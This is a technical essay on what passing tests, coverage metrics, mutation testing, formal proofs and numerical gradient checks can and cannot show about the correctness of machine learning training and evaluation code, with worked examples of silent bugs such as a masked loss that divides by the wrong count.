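# What test coverage can and cannot certify about machine learning research code

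## Research code, silent bugs and what certification would mean

Machine learning research code is software for training models, measuring what they can do and turning the measurements into results. Like any software, it has bugs. Many stop the program with an error message, and somebody fixes them the same day. Others let the program finish and produce a model, score or graph that looks reasonable but is wrong. Developers usually guard against bugs by testing, which means running the code on chosen inputs and checking the outputs. Software engineers have long asked what passing tests justify believing about a program. The question is harder for machine learning research code because nobody has the right answer to check against for most of what it computes.

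### From raw records to a reported score

Tran and Dang (2026), in *Cross-Stack Validation of Language-Model Training*, adapted a small language model to 168,574 clinical questions and answers, and their project has most of the usual parts. The data-loading code first reads each record and formats it with a chat template, the fixed pattern of markers and turns that the released model learned in its original training. It then splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and a loss mask selects the tokens that the model should learn to produce, in this case only those in the answers. The model is a chain of layers, each of which combines its inputs using adjustable numbers called weights. It outputs a probability for every possible next token.

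The loss condenses the model's errors into one number. For language models it is usually the mean cross-entropy, L = −(1/N) Σ log p(tᵢ), where N is the number of tokens that the mask selects and p(tᵢ) is the model's probability for the token that came next. The code then computes the gradient, which is the derivative of L with respect to each weight, or how fast L would change if that weight moved slightly. An optimizer moves each weight a little in a direction that should lower L. Tran and Dang's run took 10,536 such steps.

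Their model fitted on one graphics processor (GPU). Larger models do not, so distributed execution splits the weights, the data or both across many GPUs, which exchange partial results at every step. Each exchange can introduce a bug. *TTrace* (2025), which describes a tool for checking distributed training, lists bugs in which the GPUs communicate in the wrong order or in the wrong groups, making the combined result wrong.

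After training, an evaluation harness gives the model tasks, runs any answers that need to be executed, such as computer programs, and computes the score. A grader inside the harness marks each output. In reinforcement learning, a grader also supplies the reward that the model trains on, so an error in the grader changes the model as well as its reported results. After evaluation, analysis code averages the scores, compares models and draws the graphs.

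Errors in the code that evaluates or runs a trained model can be mistaken for properties of the model. At one point in Tran and Dang's project, the evaluation code ran the model without its adapter, the small set of extra weights that training had produced. The measured loss stayed at the untrained model's value at every checkpoint, which made it look as if training wasn't working. The engines that run trained models have the same problem. *Ekka* (2026) covers 70 reports of errors in such engines, and the most common symptom, at 43.8%, was output that read well enough on the surface but scored lower on benchmarks.

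*Plumbline* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Amazon uses to validate language-model training. The paper points out that a training job combines frameworks and libraries that different teams change on their own schedules. A part can pass its own tests and still fail in a particular combination.

### Silent bugs

A silent bug is a defect that raises no error and leaves a run looking normal. *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) contrasts it with a crash bug, which standard tools can detect from symptoms such as an exception, a hang or a memory error. *torchtest2* (Gwardys, 2026) gives everyday examples of silent bugs. A programmer may define a layer but never call it, or replace the model's last layer after creating the optimizer, so that the optimizer still holds the old layer's weights and the new ones never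 change. The code may also ignore the mask that should hide part of the input. In all of these cases, the program runs and the loss goes down somewhat.

Most people look for a falling loss, but this is weak evidence that the code is correct, since it shows only that the model is fitting whatever data it receives. Training also compensates for defects. *A Recipe for Training Neural Networks* (Karpathy, 2019) describes a programmer who mirrors images to enlarge a dataset but forgets to mirror the labels. The network may still work quite well, because it can learn to recognise the mirrored images and flip its predictions for them. If a faulty reshaping operation mixes data across examples, the network will typically learn to ignore data from the other examples.

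Wen and colleagues report a starker case. While loading OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, a training framework swapped the rows and columns of a weight matrix in each of 32 experts, the sub-networks among which the model divides its work. The matrices are square, so checking their shapes could not reveal the error. Training started at a loss of 17.08, where a correct load gives 1.48, but the loss then fell and the run passed the checks for stable training. Anyone who knew the correct starting loss would have caught the bug at once, but it could not be detected from the downward trend alone.

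Even the first loss value can look right when the code is faulty. *ATTUNE* (2026), a paper on tuning the speed of training, included experiments with planted faults. Shifting the labels by one token raised the first loss by at least 190%, an obvious change. But the checks missed two other faults. Zeroing the load-balancing loss, a term that keeps a model's experts about equally busy, changed the first loss by 0.00%. Shifting the loss mask by one token changed it by 2.0%, while runs with no fault varied by up to 1.98%.

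The finished model's accuracy does not reliably show whether the code has a bug either. Every model makes mistakes, so a wrong prediction does not imply a bug. Ben Braiek and Khomh (2022) add, in *Testing Feedforward Neural Networks Training Programs*, that it is unclear how much accuracy a correct training program should deliver on a given problem. A researcher who gets 71% where correct code would have given 74% has no particular reason to look for a bug.

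### The oracle problem

A test oracle is whatever a test uses to decide whether an output is right or wrong. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, traces the term to William Howden in 1978 and defines it formally. An oracle D is a function that takes a record, a, of what a tester did to a system and how the system responded, and returns true or false. It may be partial, giving no verdict on some records. The paper measures D against the ground truth G, an ideal oracle that always gives the right answer but that nobody has outside trivial cases. D is sound if D(a) ⇒ G(a), meaning everything it accepts is correct, and complete if G(a) ⇒ D(a), meaning it accepts everything correct. A smoke test is a short run that checks only that the code executes and gives a finite result. Its oracle is close to complete but far from sound, because it accepts nearly every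 correct program and nearly every silent bug.

The oracle problem is the difficulty of getting a reliable oracle, meaning a way to tell whether a program's output is correct. Mughal and Bilal (2026), in *LLM-Based Test Oracles*, explain it with a function that decides whether a year is a leap year. The function returns false for 1900, and a tester can call that correct only by knowing from another source that 1900 was not a leap year. Such knowledge is easy to get for calendars but mostly not for training code. Ben Braiek and Khomh note that people write a training program to find the answer, namely the weights, so there is no conventional oracle to test it with. The libraries that training code relies on have much the same problem, since eight of the nine kinds of silent library bug that Zhang and colleagues distinguish lack a general oracle.

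Tran and Dang observe two further complications in training. An error at one update affects every later update, and randomness means that even two correct runs will not agree exactly. Fixing the random seed does not always remove this variation. Wen and colleagues cite a measurement in which identical runs with fixed seeds differed in accuracy by up to 2.9 points, enough that a bug that lowers accuracy by two points can go unnoticed. The noise can be much smaller. In one case that Wen and colleagues traced, an optimizer did not restore its step count after a restart, and the loss differed from that of an uninterrupted run by up to 3.7%. Repeated uninterrupted runs differed by at most 0.02%, so anyone who had measured both could tell that the larger difference was not noise.

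Research code also changes from week to week. A common shortcut is to record the code's current output and fail any later version whose output differs. The current output becomes the standard of correctness, so, as Mughal and Bilal point out, the test catches later changes but not bugs that are already there. Such tests are also awkward in research because many changes are supposed to alter the output.

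### Four ways of testing

Coverage metrics describe the tests more than the outputs. Line coverage is the share of lines that a test suite executes, and branch coverage is the share of decision outcomes it executes, such as the two ways an if-statement can go. Mutation testing plants small faults, called mutants, in the code and counts how many the tests detect.

A property-based test checks that a rule holds for many generated inputs. The rule might be that a function returns probabilities between 0 and 1. It can also be a metamorphic relation, which specifies how the output must change, or stay the same, when the input changes in a known way. For example, shuffling the examples in a batch should reorder a trained model's predictions to match, without changing their values.

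A differential test runs two implementations on the same input and compares their outputs, treating one, the reference implementation, as correct. Because computers round their arithmetic, the tester has to choose a tolerance, the largest numerical difference that still counts as agreement.

A numerical gradient check compares the derivatives the code computes with estimates made by changing the inputs slightly and measuring how much the output changes. It needs no second implementation because the estimates use the function under test.

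### Six classes of bug

Whether a test can catch a bug depends a good deal on the kind of mistake that caused it. Silent bugs in training and evaluation code fall roughly into six classes.

- Wrong formula: a programmer means to clip the gradients, to limit the size of each update, but clips the loss, and training then ignores the outlying examples. The case is Karpathy's.
- Wrong derivative: some weights of DeepSeek-V4-Flash received eight times their gradient when eight GPUs shared the work, because the code combined across GPUs a gradient that it had already combined. Wen and colleagues found this one.
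- Leak between things that should be independent: a framework packs several documents into one training sequence, and a layer lets one document read its neighbour's text.
- Fault where two components meet: Tran and Dang's code rendered the training text in a generic chat layout and not in the one that the base model had learned, which put the loss on held-out examples 5.8% above the reference run while every training metric looked healthy.
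- Omission: the loss mask for GLM-5.3-Flash left out the token that ends a reply, so the training that Wen and colleagues examined did not teach the model to stop.
- Wrong specification, faithfully implemented: a team reuses a schedule that cuts the learning rate (the size of the optimizer's steps) at the 30th pass through the data. That suits the image collection ImageNet, but on a dataset of another size the cut can come before the model has converged, although the code follows the schedule exactly.

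These categories overlap. The missing end-of-reply token, for instance, is also a mismatch between a framework and the model's official chat template. It matters more for testing that many of these bugs lie outside the model's own layers. Gwardys took two collections of real silent bugs and counted how many a tester could reach with only a model and one batch of data, before any training. The count was 3 of 28 bugs from the programmers' forum Stack Overflow and 3 of 18 silent errors from earlier research on training runs.

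### Three strengths of certification

Certifying code means justifying a stated claim about it. The weakest such claim is that the oracle accepted the code's outputs for the tested inputs x₁, …, xₙ. A claim about any other input needs a further argument, for example that the function is so simple that a mistake would show up on almost every input. Such arguments are often good, but they come from the tester's knowledge of the code rather than from the passing tests.

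A stronger claim bounds the failure rate, in the form "with confidence 1 − δ, the probability that the code fails on a random input from the distribution Q is below ε". The tester has to draw the inputs at random from Q and needs an oracle that recognises failures. The bound holds only for Q, so tests on short inputs cannot bound the failure rate on long ones, however many tests pass. The standard recipe for DeepSeek-V4-Flash ran without trouble on rows of a few hundred tokens, but on a realistic workload, with rows of up to 4,914 tokens, Wen and colleagues saw it run out of memory in the first backward pass, the part of a training step that computes the gradient.

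The strongest claim is a proof that the code meets a specification on every input the specification covers. Wen and colleagues mention TrainVerify as related work. This tool proves that a plan for spreading training over many devices is equivalent to the single-device plan. Such a proof rules out a class of mistakes in the distributed plan, even on untested inputs, but it does not check that the single-device plan is correct. If that plan divides the loss by the wrong N, the distributed plan does too, and the theorem is still true. For the same reason, code that faithfully implements a wrong specification can satisfy a claim of any strength if the oracle or formal specification contains the same mistake.

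Each of these claims also applies to only one version of the code under one configuration. Wen and colleagues therefore test the settings that a user will train with, confirm that the job runs the intended library versions, and note which version of the checks produced each verdict. If a check cannot complete its comparison, they record the result as inconclusive or not evaluated, never as a pass. A research group that edits its training loop every week would have to repeat most of this work each time.

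## What can be proved from a test suite that passes

When every test passes, the code may be correct, or the tests may be too weak to detect its faults. Rerunning them won't show which is true. Groce, Alipour and Gopinath (2014) argue in *Coverage and Its Discontents* that coverage is most useful in this situation, because a tool can measure it even when no test fails.

### Four kinds of coverage

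Tests have full line coverage when they execute every line of the code, full branch coverage when they produce every outcome of every decision, and full path coverage when they follow every possible route from start to finish.

Modified condition/decision coverage, or MC/DC, requires tests showing that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own. For the decision `training and has_padding`, which has two conditions, three tests are enough: one with both conditions true, one with only the first true and one with only the second true. A decision with ten conditions has 1,024 combinations, but MC/DC can be met with as few as 11 tests. The criterion is best known from aviation. Hayhurst's *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* explains how to assess it for aircraft software under level A of the standard DO-178B, and NASA requires 100% MC/DC for safety-critical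 code.

Full path coverage implies full branch coverage, which implies full line coverage. MC/DC also implies branch coverage. The reverse implications do not hold. If an if-statement trims padding when there is any and has no else, one padded input executes every line but doesn't test the case where the condition is false. Two if-statements in a row have four paths, but two tests can cover all their branches.

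Path coverage and MC/DC do not imply each other. Two tests, one with both conditions true and one with both false, follow both paths through `if training and has_padding` without showing that either condition affects the outcome by itself. If the code instead checked each condition in its own if-statement, one after the other, the same two tests would satisfy MC/DC but follow only two of the four paths.

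Loops make full path coverage infeasible in practice. Tran and Dang's training run took 10,536 steps, and a loop of that length with one if-statement inside has 2^10,536 possible paths.

Code without decisions has no branches, so its branch coverage is full even if no test calls it. The definitions in Hayhurst's tutorial, which Rapita Systems reproduces in a table, therefore also require the tests to use every point of entry and exit.

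### From a faulty line to a failed test

Four things must happen for a faulty line to make a test fail. The test must execute the line. The line must then put the program into a wrong state, for instance by storing a wrong number in a variable. That error must reach an output, and an assertion must check the output and fail.

Voas (1992), in *PIE*, described a way to estimate the first three of these statistically: the probability that a piece of code executes, that it affects the program's data and that the affected data changes the output. The fourth condition came later. *Suggestions on Test Suite Improvements with Automatic Infection and Propagation Analysis* (2019) credits it to Li and Offutt, who pointed out that an automated test's oracle must also reveal the failure. For a randomly chosen test, the probability of detecting a given bug is a product:

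P(detected) = P(executed) × P(state goes wrong | executed) × P(reaches an output | state wrong) × P(assertion rejects it | output wrong)

Coverage gives information about only the first factor. If no test executes a line, no test can have caught a mistake in it. If some test does execute the line, the other three factors can still be zero. Researchers who study the third factor use the term "coincidental correctness", which in *Coincidental Correctness in the Defects4J Benchmark* (2018) covers tests that pass even though the program's state went wrong during execution.

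Groce and colleagues compare two famous security bugs. In Apple's "goto fail" bug, a duplicated jump statement made the program skip the call that should have verified a signature. No test could execute that call, and a coverage report would have shown the gap immediately. In Heartbleed, a bug in the encryption library OpenSSL, the code copied as many bytes as the other computer requested without checking that the message contained that many. Tests could execute that line and all the lines around it repeatedly without exposing the fault, which appears only when a request gives a false length. Groce and colleagues therefore expect that suites able to expose Heartbleed and suites unable to do so would have the same line and branch coverage. Even a suite that sent a false length might have passed, because OpenSSL managed its own memory in a way that made the invalid read appear valid to tools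 designed to detect such reads.

Silent bugs in training code can escape detection at any of these points. With the transposed gpt-oss-20b weights, the error reached the first loss value, and only an assertion to catch it was missing. Omissions are harder to detect with coverage tools, because missing code has no line to mark as unexecuted.

### A loss that divides by the wrong number

Texts in a batch have different lengths, so training code pads the shorter ones and uses a mask to exclude the padding from the loss. The mask has a 1 at each position that counts and a 0 at each position that doesn't. Here is a faulty version of the calculation:

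```
def masked_loss(losses, mask):
    return (losses * mask).sum() / losses.numel()
```

The function divides by `losses.numel()`, which counts all positions, when it should divide by `mask.sum()`, the number of unmasked positions. With four losses of 2 and no padding, both versions return 8/4 = 2. If the last two positions are padding, the sum is 4, so the function should return 4/2 = 2, but it returns 4/4 = 1.

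The function has one line of code and no decisions, so a single call gives full line, branch, path and MC/DC coverage. Each of the four tests below achieves this by itself.

| Losses | Mask | Right answer | Code returns | The test asserts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 2, 2 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 2 | 2 | result is 2 | pass |
| 0, 0, 2, 2 | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | result is 0 | pass |
| 2, 2, 2, 2 | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 2 | 1 | result is finite | pass |
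| 2, 2, 2, 2 | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 2 | 1 | result is 2 | fail |

Without padding, the two divisors are equal, so the state never goes wrong. When the unmasked losses are zero, the code divides by the wrong number but still gets zero, so the error never reaches the output. The smoke test produces a wrong output but doesn't check its value. Only the last test detects the bug, yet all four tests look the same in a coverage report.

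In a real run the bug would be hard to see because the loss would still fall. If only m of N positions count, the code returns m/N times the correct loss, and the gradient shrinks by the same factor. As long as m/N stays constant, this amounts to a lower learning rate, and the common optimizer Adam mostly cancels the effect because it rescales each gradient by its recent size. When the amount of padding varies, heavily padded batches have too little influence on the model.

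Mutation testing does better on this example. A standard mutant replaces the multiplication in `losses * mask` with a division. Dividing by a mask of ones changes nothing, so the mutant survives the unpadded test, and a tester who asks why will probably add a test with padding. This doesn't always work. Groce and colleagues examined the output of a widely used mutation tool for C and found no mutant that seemed to correspond to detecting Heartbleed's invalid read.

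### Decisions hidden in the data

If the same function looped over the positions, it would contain the line `if mask[i]:`. That condition would always be true in the unpadded test, and a branch-coverage report would flag the untested false branch. Researchers rarely write such loops because they are slow in Python. They write vectorised code, which applies one operation to a whole array and leaves the loop to compiled library code. The code multiplies each position's value by 1 to count it or 0 to skip it, and a Python coverage tool records a single line with no branches.

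The same happens to many other choices in machine learning code, such as selecting elements by indexing, replacing values with an element-wise "where" operation, and hiding future tokens by adding a large negative number to their scores. *TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) lists masking mistakes, padding conventions and unintended broadcasting among the ordinary errors behind many deep learning failures. Broadcasting automatically stretches a small array to fit a larger one. One of the paper's examples adds a bias, which should have one entry per class, along the wrong axis of a table of scores. If the batch has as many examples as there are classes, the shapes fit and the code runs without an error. One test covers this line too, because it has no branch.

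Full coverage of vectorised code shows little more than that somebody ran the function. Coverage can still be a useful statistical indicator of how well a suite finds faults if suites with higher coverage tend to find more of them even after accounting for suite size. Groce and colleagues considered that an open question in 2014. In their data from a JavaScript engine, the correlation between coverage and faults found mostly disappeared once they separated the suites by the method used to generate them.

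### What n passes say about the failure rate

Random sampling supports a claim about inputs that nobody tested. Suppose that the code fails on a share p of the inputs it meets in real use. A tester draws n of those inputs independently and checks each with a reliable oracle. The probability that one input passes is 1 − p, so the probability that all n pass is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives the largest failure rate that n passes leave plausible:

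(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. For 100 passes, p is 2.95%. If the true failure rate were any higher, all 100 tests would pass less than 5% of the time. Ruling out rates above 1% takes 299 passes, and ruling out rates above one in a million takes about three million. The same arithmetic applies to a random sample of records from a reward dataset.

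This guarantee is weak for training, because a failure rate just under 3% would still mean about 310 faulty updates in a run of 10,536 steps. If 1% of real batches contain padding, the faulty masked loss has a 37% chance of passing 100 tests on randomly drawn batches, even when each test compares the result with the right answer.

Most generated tests do not have the same distribution of inputs as real use, so the bound does not apply directly to real use. A hand-written generator for the masked loss might always produce a mask of ones, and passing its tests would not show whether the loss handles padded batches correctly. Some generators depart from realistic inputs on purpose. In swarm testing, which Groce and colleagues used on the JavaScript engine, the generator changes its probabilities from test to test because this typically improves both coverage and the number of faults found. Passes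 from these tests can't simply go into the formula.

A tester can sometimes extend the bound to real use. If no input is more than c times as likely in real use as it is in the generator, the real failure rate is at most c times the generator's rate. With c = 10, 100 passes bound the real failure rate at about 30%. If the generator can never produce some input that occurs in practice, no finite c exists, so the argument fails.

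Code written to pass a benchmark makes the problem worse. *Proving LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Correct and Safe* (Browne, Lee and Salvi, 2026) describes earlier findings on KernelBench, a benchmark that tests how well language models write GPU kernels, the small programs that carry out operations such as matrix multiplication on a GPU. Some generated kernels appeared correct on inputs from the benchmark's distribution but failed on broader ones. Testing with new random inputs from that distribution would have missed the same failures.

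### What a formal proof adds

A proof holds for every input its theorem covers, however rare. Selsam, Liang and Dill (2017) describe their work in *Developing Bug-Free Machine Learning Systems With Formal Mathematics* as the first use of machine-checked proof to build a machine learning system. They used Lean, a language for writing programs, theorems and proofs, in which a small checker verifies each step of a proof.

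A programmer who needs the derivative of log(1 + e^x), which is e^x/(1 + e^x), might write 1/(1 + e^x) by mistake. A test at x = 0 runs every line of the code and passes, because both formulas give 1/2 there. An attempt to prove the code correct fails, because it requires showing that the two formulas are equal for every x. The equation that can't be proved contains the formula the programmer should have written.

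The full system, Certigrad, computes gradients for models in which some steps draw random numbers. Ordinary tests are awkward here because correct code returns a different gradient each time. Selsam and colleagues proved that the gradients are right on average:

E[bprop(g, θ, X)] = ∇_θ E[cost(g, X)]

Here g is the model's computation graph, θ its parameters, X the values that a random run produces, and bprop the code being proved correct. The left side is the average gradient the code returns, and the right side is the true gradient of the average loss. The work exposed two mistakes in a short piece of code that stores intermediate results for reuse. It also showed that the first specification lacked necessary conditions, such as the requirement that no two nodes of the graph share an identifier. A Certigrad model trained on images of handwritten digits learned as well as the same model in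 TensorFlow and took 7% longer per pass through the data.

Certigrad also left gaps, which its developers listed. The theorem is about real numbers, but the program uses rounded floating-point ones. The program also uses an unverified library, Eigen, for its matrix operations. And the proof relies on assumed mathematical facts, or axioms, any of which could be false. The harmless-looking rule that x/x = 1 for every x, including zero, is enough to prove that 0 = 1. Selsam and colleagues began with axioms that left out some necessary conditions. Fixing them later added two conditions to the theorem but required no change to the code.

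### Verified code in 2025 and 2026

Much of the recent work concerns GPU kernels, because language models now write them faster than experts can review them. The results have improved quickly. *ProofWright* (2025) reported proofs of memory safety and freedom from data races for 74% of the generated kernels on KernelBench's first level, but proved only some element-wise kernels equivalent to their specification. (In a data race, two threads use the same memory cell at the same time, at least one writes to it, and the result can depend on which comes first.) Browne and colleagues gave 30 KernelBench problems to AI agents that wrote both the kernels and the proofs. With Claude Opus 5, the agents proved equivalence to the PyTorch specification for all 30 problems and also proved thread safety for 22.

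In *LARK*, Zhang, Nie and colleagues (2026) proved nine of ten kernels from widely used open-source projects equivalent to PyTorch references. Their system rejected the tenth because one thread could read a cell while another was writing to it. The kernel then discards the value it read, so the race never affects an output and no test of outputs could find it. The paper also gives an example of a more harmful race, in a matrix multiplication where a missing barrier lets one thread overwrite data that another is still reading. That kernel can still pass every test if the threads on the test machine happen to finish in a safe order. Testing more inputs doesn't help much, since the bug depends on timing.

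Other proofs deal with gradients and distributed training. George and colleagues proved that their backpropagation computes the true derivative for any computation graph whose operations have correct derivative rules. *Automatic Certified Differentiation in Lean* (Shahin, 2026) presents a tool that returns a derivative with a proof and the range of inputs on which it holds. So far, the tool works only for functions of one variable. According to *Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* (2026), TrainVerify can handle models at frontier scale because it proves a distributed plan correct one stage at a time and uses reduced tensor shapes.

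### What a proof still takes on trust

Each of these theorems is about a mathematical model of the code, and the choice of model determines which bugs the proof can rule out. Zhang, Nie and colleagues use exact real numbers, so their proofs don't cover rounding or overflow, which they leave to tests. Browne and colleagues use 32-bit floating-point numbers. Their checker rejected a kernel for ReLU, the function that replaces negative numbers with zero, because it returned −0 for an input of −0 where the reference returns +0. Over the real numbers, −0 and +0 are equal, so the kernel is correct. This difference would hardly matter in most machine learning models, but others do. For example, a naive softmax is correct over the real numbers but can overflow on a GPU.

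The floating-point proofs also have gaps. Browne and colleagues translate each parallel kernel into a sequential program and prove the theorem about that program, so the result depends on the translation and an automated solver being correct. Their proofs treat the exponential as an unknown function that is the same in the reference and the kernel. This assumption can fail if the reference runs on a CPU and the kernel on a GPU, since the two may round exponentials differently. The theorem does not cover the compiler that turns the kernel's source code into machine instructions.

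LARK assumes that its model of the hardware is correct. The researchers tested its definition of each GPU operation against a real GPU on random inputs before using it. An AI agent wrote the Lean version of the PyTorch reference, and the evidence that this version is correct is also a set of tests. The guarantee for all inputs therefore still depends on finite tests, although people can review these parts once and use them for many kernels. Nine of the ten production kernels also changed slightly in meaning when they were entered into the system. For example, a 64-bit index was read as a 32-bit one. The theorems apply to the changed versions.

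A kernel proof also inherits any mistake in its specification, just as TrainVerify's proofs inherit mistakes in the single-device plan. If the PyTorch version of the masked loss wrongly divides by the total number of positions, including padding, somebody has to read the code to notice. George and colleagues give a similar example, in which a robustness certificate is for the wrong padding convention.

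## What a numerical gradient check proves

A numerical gradient check takes its estimates from the function under test. This makes the check easy to write, but it also means that a mistake in the function itself affects both sides of the comparison.

### How programs compute derivatives

Researchers rarely work out gradients by hand. Libraries such as PyTorch use automatic differentiation, which breaks a calculation into elementary operations with known derivatives and combines those derivatives with the chain rule. Yang, Tu and colleagues (2023), in *Fuzzing Automatic Differentiation in Deep-Learning Libraries*, give the example f = log(x₁x₂) + sin(x₁) at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 2. The program computes the product, 2, then its logarithm, 0.69, then sin(1), 0.84, and adds the last two to get 1.53. It then works backwards through these steps to find the derivatives. The derivative of the logarithm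 at 2 is 0.5, and the derivative of the product with respect to x₂ is x₁ = 1, so the derivative of f with respect to x₂ is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. For x₁, the logarithm contributes 0.5 × 2 = 1 and the sine contributes cos(1) = 0.54, for a total of 1.54.

This backward order, called reverse mode, gives the derivatives of one output with respect to every input in a single pass. It suits training, where one loss depends on billions of weights. Forward mode goes from the inputs to the output and needs a separate pass for each input.

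In either mode, somebody has to supply the derivative of each elementary operation. Library developers write the derivatives for built-in operations, and researchers write them for their own, for instance when they create a faster GPU kernel. Gradient checks are mostly used to test these hand-written derivatives.

### The central difference and its error

The usual estimate of a derivative comes from two Taylor expansions around x:

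f(x + h) = f(x) + h f′(x) + (h²/2) f″(x) + (h³/6) f‴(x) + …

f(x − h) = f(x) − h f′(x) + (h²/2) f″(x) − (h³/6) f‴(x) + …

Subtracting the second from the first cancels f(x) and the f″ term. Dividing by 2h then gives the central difference:

[f(x + h) − f(x − h)] / 2h = f′(x) + (h²/6) f‴(x) + …

If M bounds the size of the third derivative near x, the leftover terms amount to about h²M/6, which shrinks as h gets smaller. Rounding has the opposite effect. A computer stores each value of f with an error of up to about ε|f|, where ε is the machine precision, so the difference of two values can be off by 2ε|f|, and dividing by 2h turns this into ε|f|/h. The total error is therefore about

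E(h) = h²M/6 + ε|f|/h

Setting the derivative of E to zero gives hM/3 = ε|f|/h², so the best step is h = (3ε|f|/M)^(1/3). NYU's *Forward Difference Formula for the First Derivative* does the same derivation with |f| = 1 and finds a minimum error of (3/2)(Mε²/3)^(1/3). The values below assume f and M are both near 1. BF16 is a 16-bit format common in training.

| Arithmetic | Machine precision ε | Best step h | Error at the best step |
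|---|---|---|---|
| 64-bit | 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 9 × 10⁻⁶ | 4 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| 32-bit | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 7 × 10⁻³ | 3 × 10⁻⁵ |
| BF16 | 7.8 × 10⁻³ | 0.3 | 0.04 |

A tester seldom knows M, so in practice the step is never quite optimal. This hardly matters in 64-bit arithmetic, where a step of 10⁻⁶, nine times too small, still gives an error of only about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. In 32-bit arithmetic, the same step gives an error of up to 0.12, which is enough to fail correct code.

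In the PyTorch forum thread *Why is nn.Linear failing gradcheck?*, a user reported that the check failed on a plain linear layer in 32-bit arithmetic. Somebody suggested raising the step to 10⁻³ or 10⁻⁴, but the user found that only 10⁻² worked. Such a large step helped because a linear function's third derivative is zero, which leaves only the rounding error in the formula, and that error falls as h grows.

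### PyTorch's gradcheck

PyTorch's function for this test, gradcheck, builds the Jacobian in two ways. For a function with n inputs and m outputs, the Jacobian is the m × n table of all the derivatives. PyTorch's *Gradcheck mechanics* (2026) explains that the numerical version changes one input at a time, filling each column with two evaluations of the function. The automatic version fills a row with each backward pass. With 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, gradcheck needs 2,000 evaluations and 1,000 backward passes before it compares a million pairs of numbers.

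By default, PyTorch's *torch.autograd.gradcheck.gradcheck* uses a step of 10⁻⁶ and a tolerance of 10⁻⁵ plus 0.1% of the derivative. According to the documentation, the check will probably fail in anything less precise than 64-bit arithmetic. The fixed part of the tolerance can hide errors in very small derivatives. For example, the sigmoid function 1/(1 + e^(−x)) has a derivative of about 6 × 10⁻⁶ at x = 12, so code that returned zero there would pass.

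The fast mode saves time by comparing a single number, vᵀJu, where J is the Jacobian, v is a random vector and u is a random vector of length 1. This takes two evaluations and one backward pass, whatever the size of J. PyTorch's description of it as faster "without affecting its correctness" is slightly overstated, because fast mode can miss an error in a single derivative. An error that doubles every derivative also doubles the combined number. But with 1,000 inputs, the entries of u are typically around 0.03, so an error in just one derivative shrinks to about 3% of its size before v scales it again, and the result can fall below the tolerance. When fast mode finds a mismatch, the slow version can show which entry is wrong.

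The default check covers only inputs that the programmer has marked as needing gradients, so it misses a weight that somebody forgot to mark. It also skips forward mode unless the tester turns it on. A related function, gradgradcheck, applies the same method to second derivatives.

### The right derivative of the wrong function

Suppose that a programmer writes a squared loss and its derivative by hand:

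```
def loss(theta):
    return theta ** 2

def loss_gradient(theta):
    return theta              # should be 2 * theta
```

At θ = 3 with h = 0.001, the central difference is (9.006001 − 8.994001)/0.002 = 6. The hand-written derivative returns 3, so the check correctly fails. At θ = 0, both values are zero, so the same incorrect code passes.

Random inputs mostly avoid points where a wrong derivative happens to give the right value. If a function and its coded derivative each follow one smooth formula (strictly, if both are analytic), the coded derivative is either right everywhere or wrong at almost every point. Passing the check at a few random inputs is then strong evidence that the derivative is right at all the others, apart from mistakes too small for the tolerance to detect. If a function switches between formulas, this argument applies to each piece separately. For example, if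 a loss uses a different formula for large errors, testing only small errors leaves the derivative of the large-error formula unchecked.

Suppose the derivative is correct but the loss has the wrong sign, so the code computes −θ². Its derivative at θ = 3 is −6, the central difference is also −6, and the check passes. Gradient descent then moves θ away from zero. A similar sign error once reversed the reward in a training run at OpenAI. The masked loss that divides by the wrong number also passes, because automatic differentiation returns the exact derivative of the faulty formula.

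Passing the check therefore proves that the backward code matches the forward code at the tested inputs, within the tolerance. The check is designed to catch only one of the six classes of silent bug, the wrong derivative.

### Kinks

ReLU has no derivative at zero, where its graph turns from flat to rising. The central difference there is (h − 0)/(2h) = 0.5, while PyTorch returns a gradient of 0, so a gradient check fails even though the code is correct. Padding and zero-initialised weights make zeros common in test inputs, so this happens more often than one might expect.

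At a corner of a convex function, PyTorch returns the smallest of the slopes of the lines that touch the graph there without rising above it. For ReLU, those slopes range from 0 to 1, so PyTorch returns 0. When the two inputs of `torch.maximum` are equal, each gets a gradient of 0.5, because (0.5, 0.5) is the shortest vector on the line between (1, 0) and (0, 1), as a reply in the forum thread *Gradient of `maximum` and `minimum` functions* explains. ReLU is the maximum of x and 0, so writing it with `torch.maximum` gives a gradient of 0.5 at zero, which passes the check, while PyTorch's own ReLU gives 0 and fails.

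Some mismatches at corners are real errors, though. *On the Correctness of Automatic Differentiation for Neural Networks with Machine-Representable Parameters* (Lee, Park and Aiken, 2023) discusses the function ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), which equals x and so has a derivative of 1 everywhere. At x = 0, automatic differentiation uses a slope of 0 for both ReLUs and returns 0, while the central difference correctly gives 1. A tester who ignores every mismatch at zero would miss this error.

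Such cases are rare in whole networks. Lee and colleagues proved that automatic differentiation gives the true derivative wherever one exists, if every layer adds a separate bias weight to each of its outputs. They also showed that the share of weight settings with no derivative is at most the number of corners in the network divided by the number of values a weight can take. For a network with a million ReLUs and 32-bit weights, that is at most about 0.02%. BF16 weights can take only 65,536 values, so the bound for the same network exceeds 100% and is useless. The theorem also assumes that the library has the right derivative for each operation, which is what a gradient check is meant to test.

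### Blocked gradients and random sampling

Programmers sometimes block a gradient on purpose. A stop-gradient operation passes a value forward unchanged but makes automatic differentiation treat it as a constant. The central difference still measures the effect of that value, so the check fails. It fails in the same way if somebody blocks the gradient by accident, so telling the two apart requires knowing what the programmer intended.

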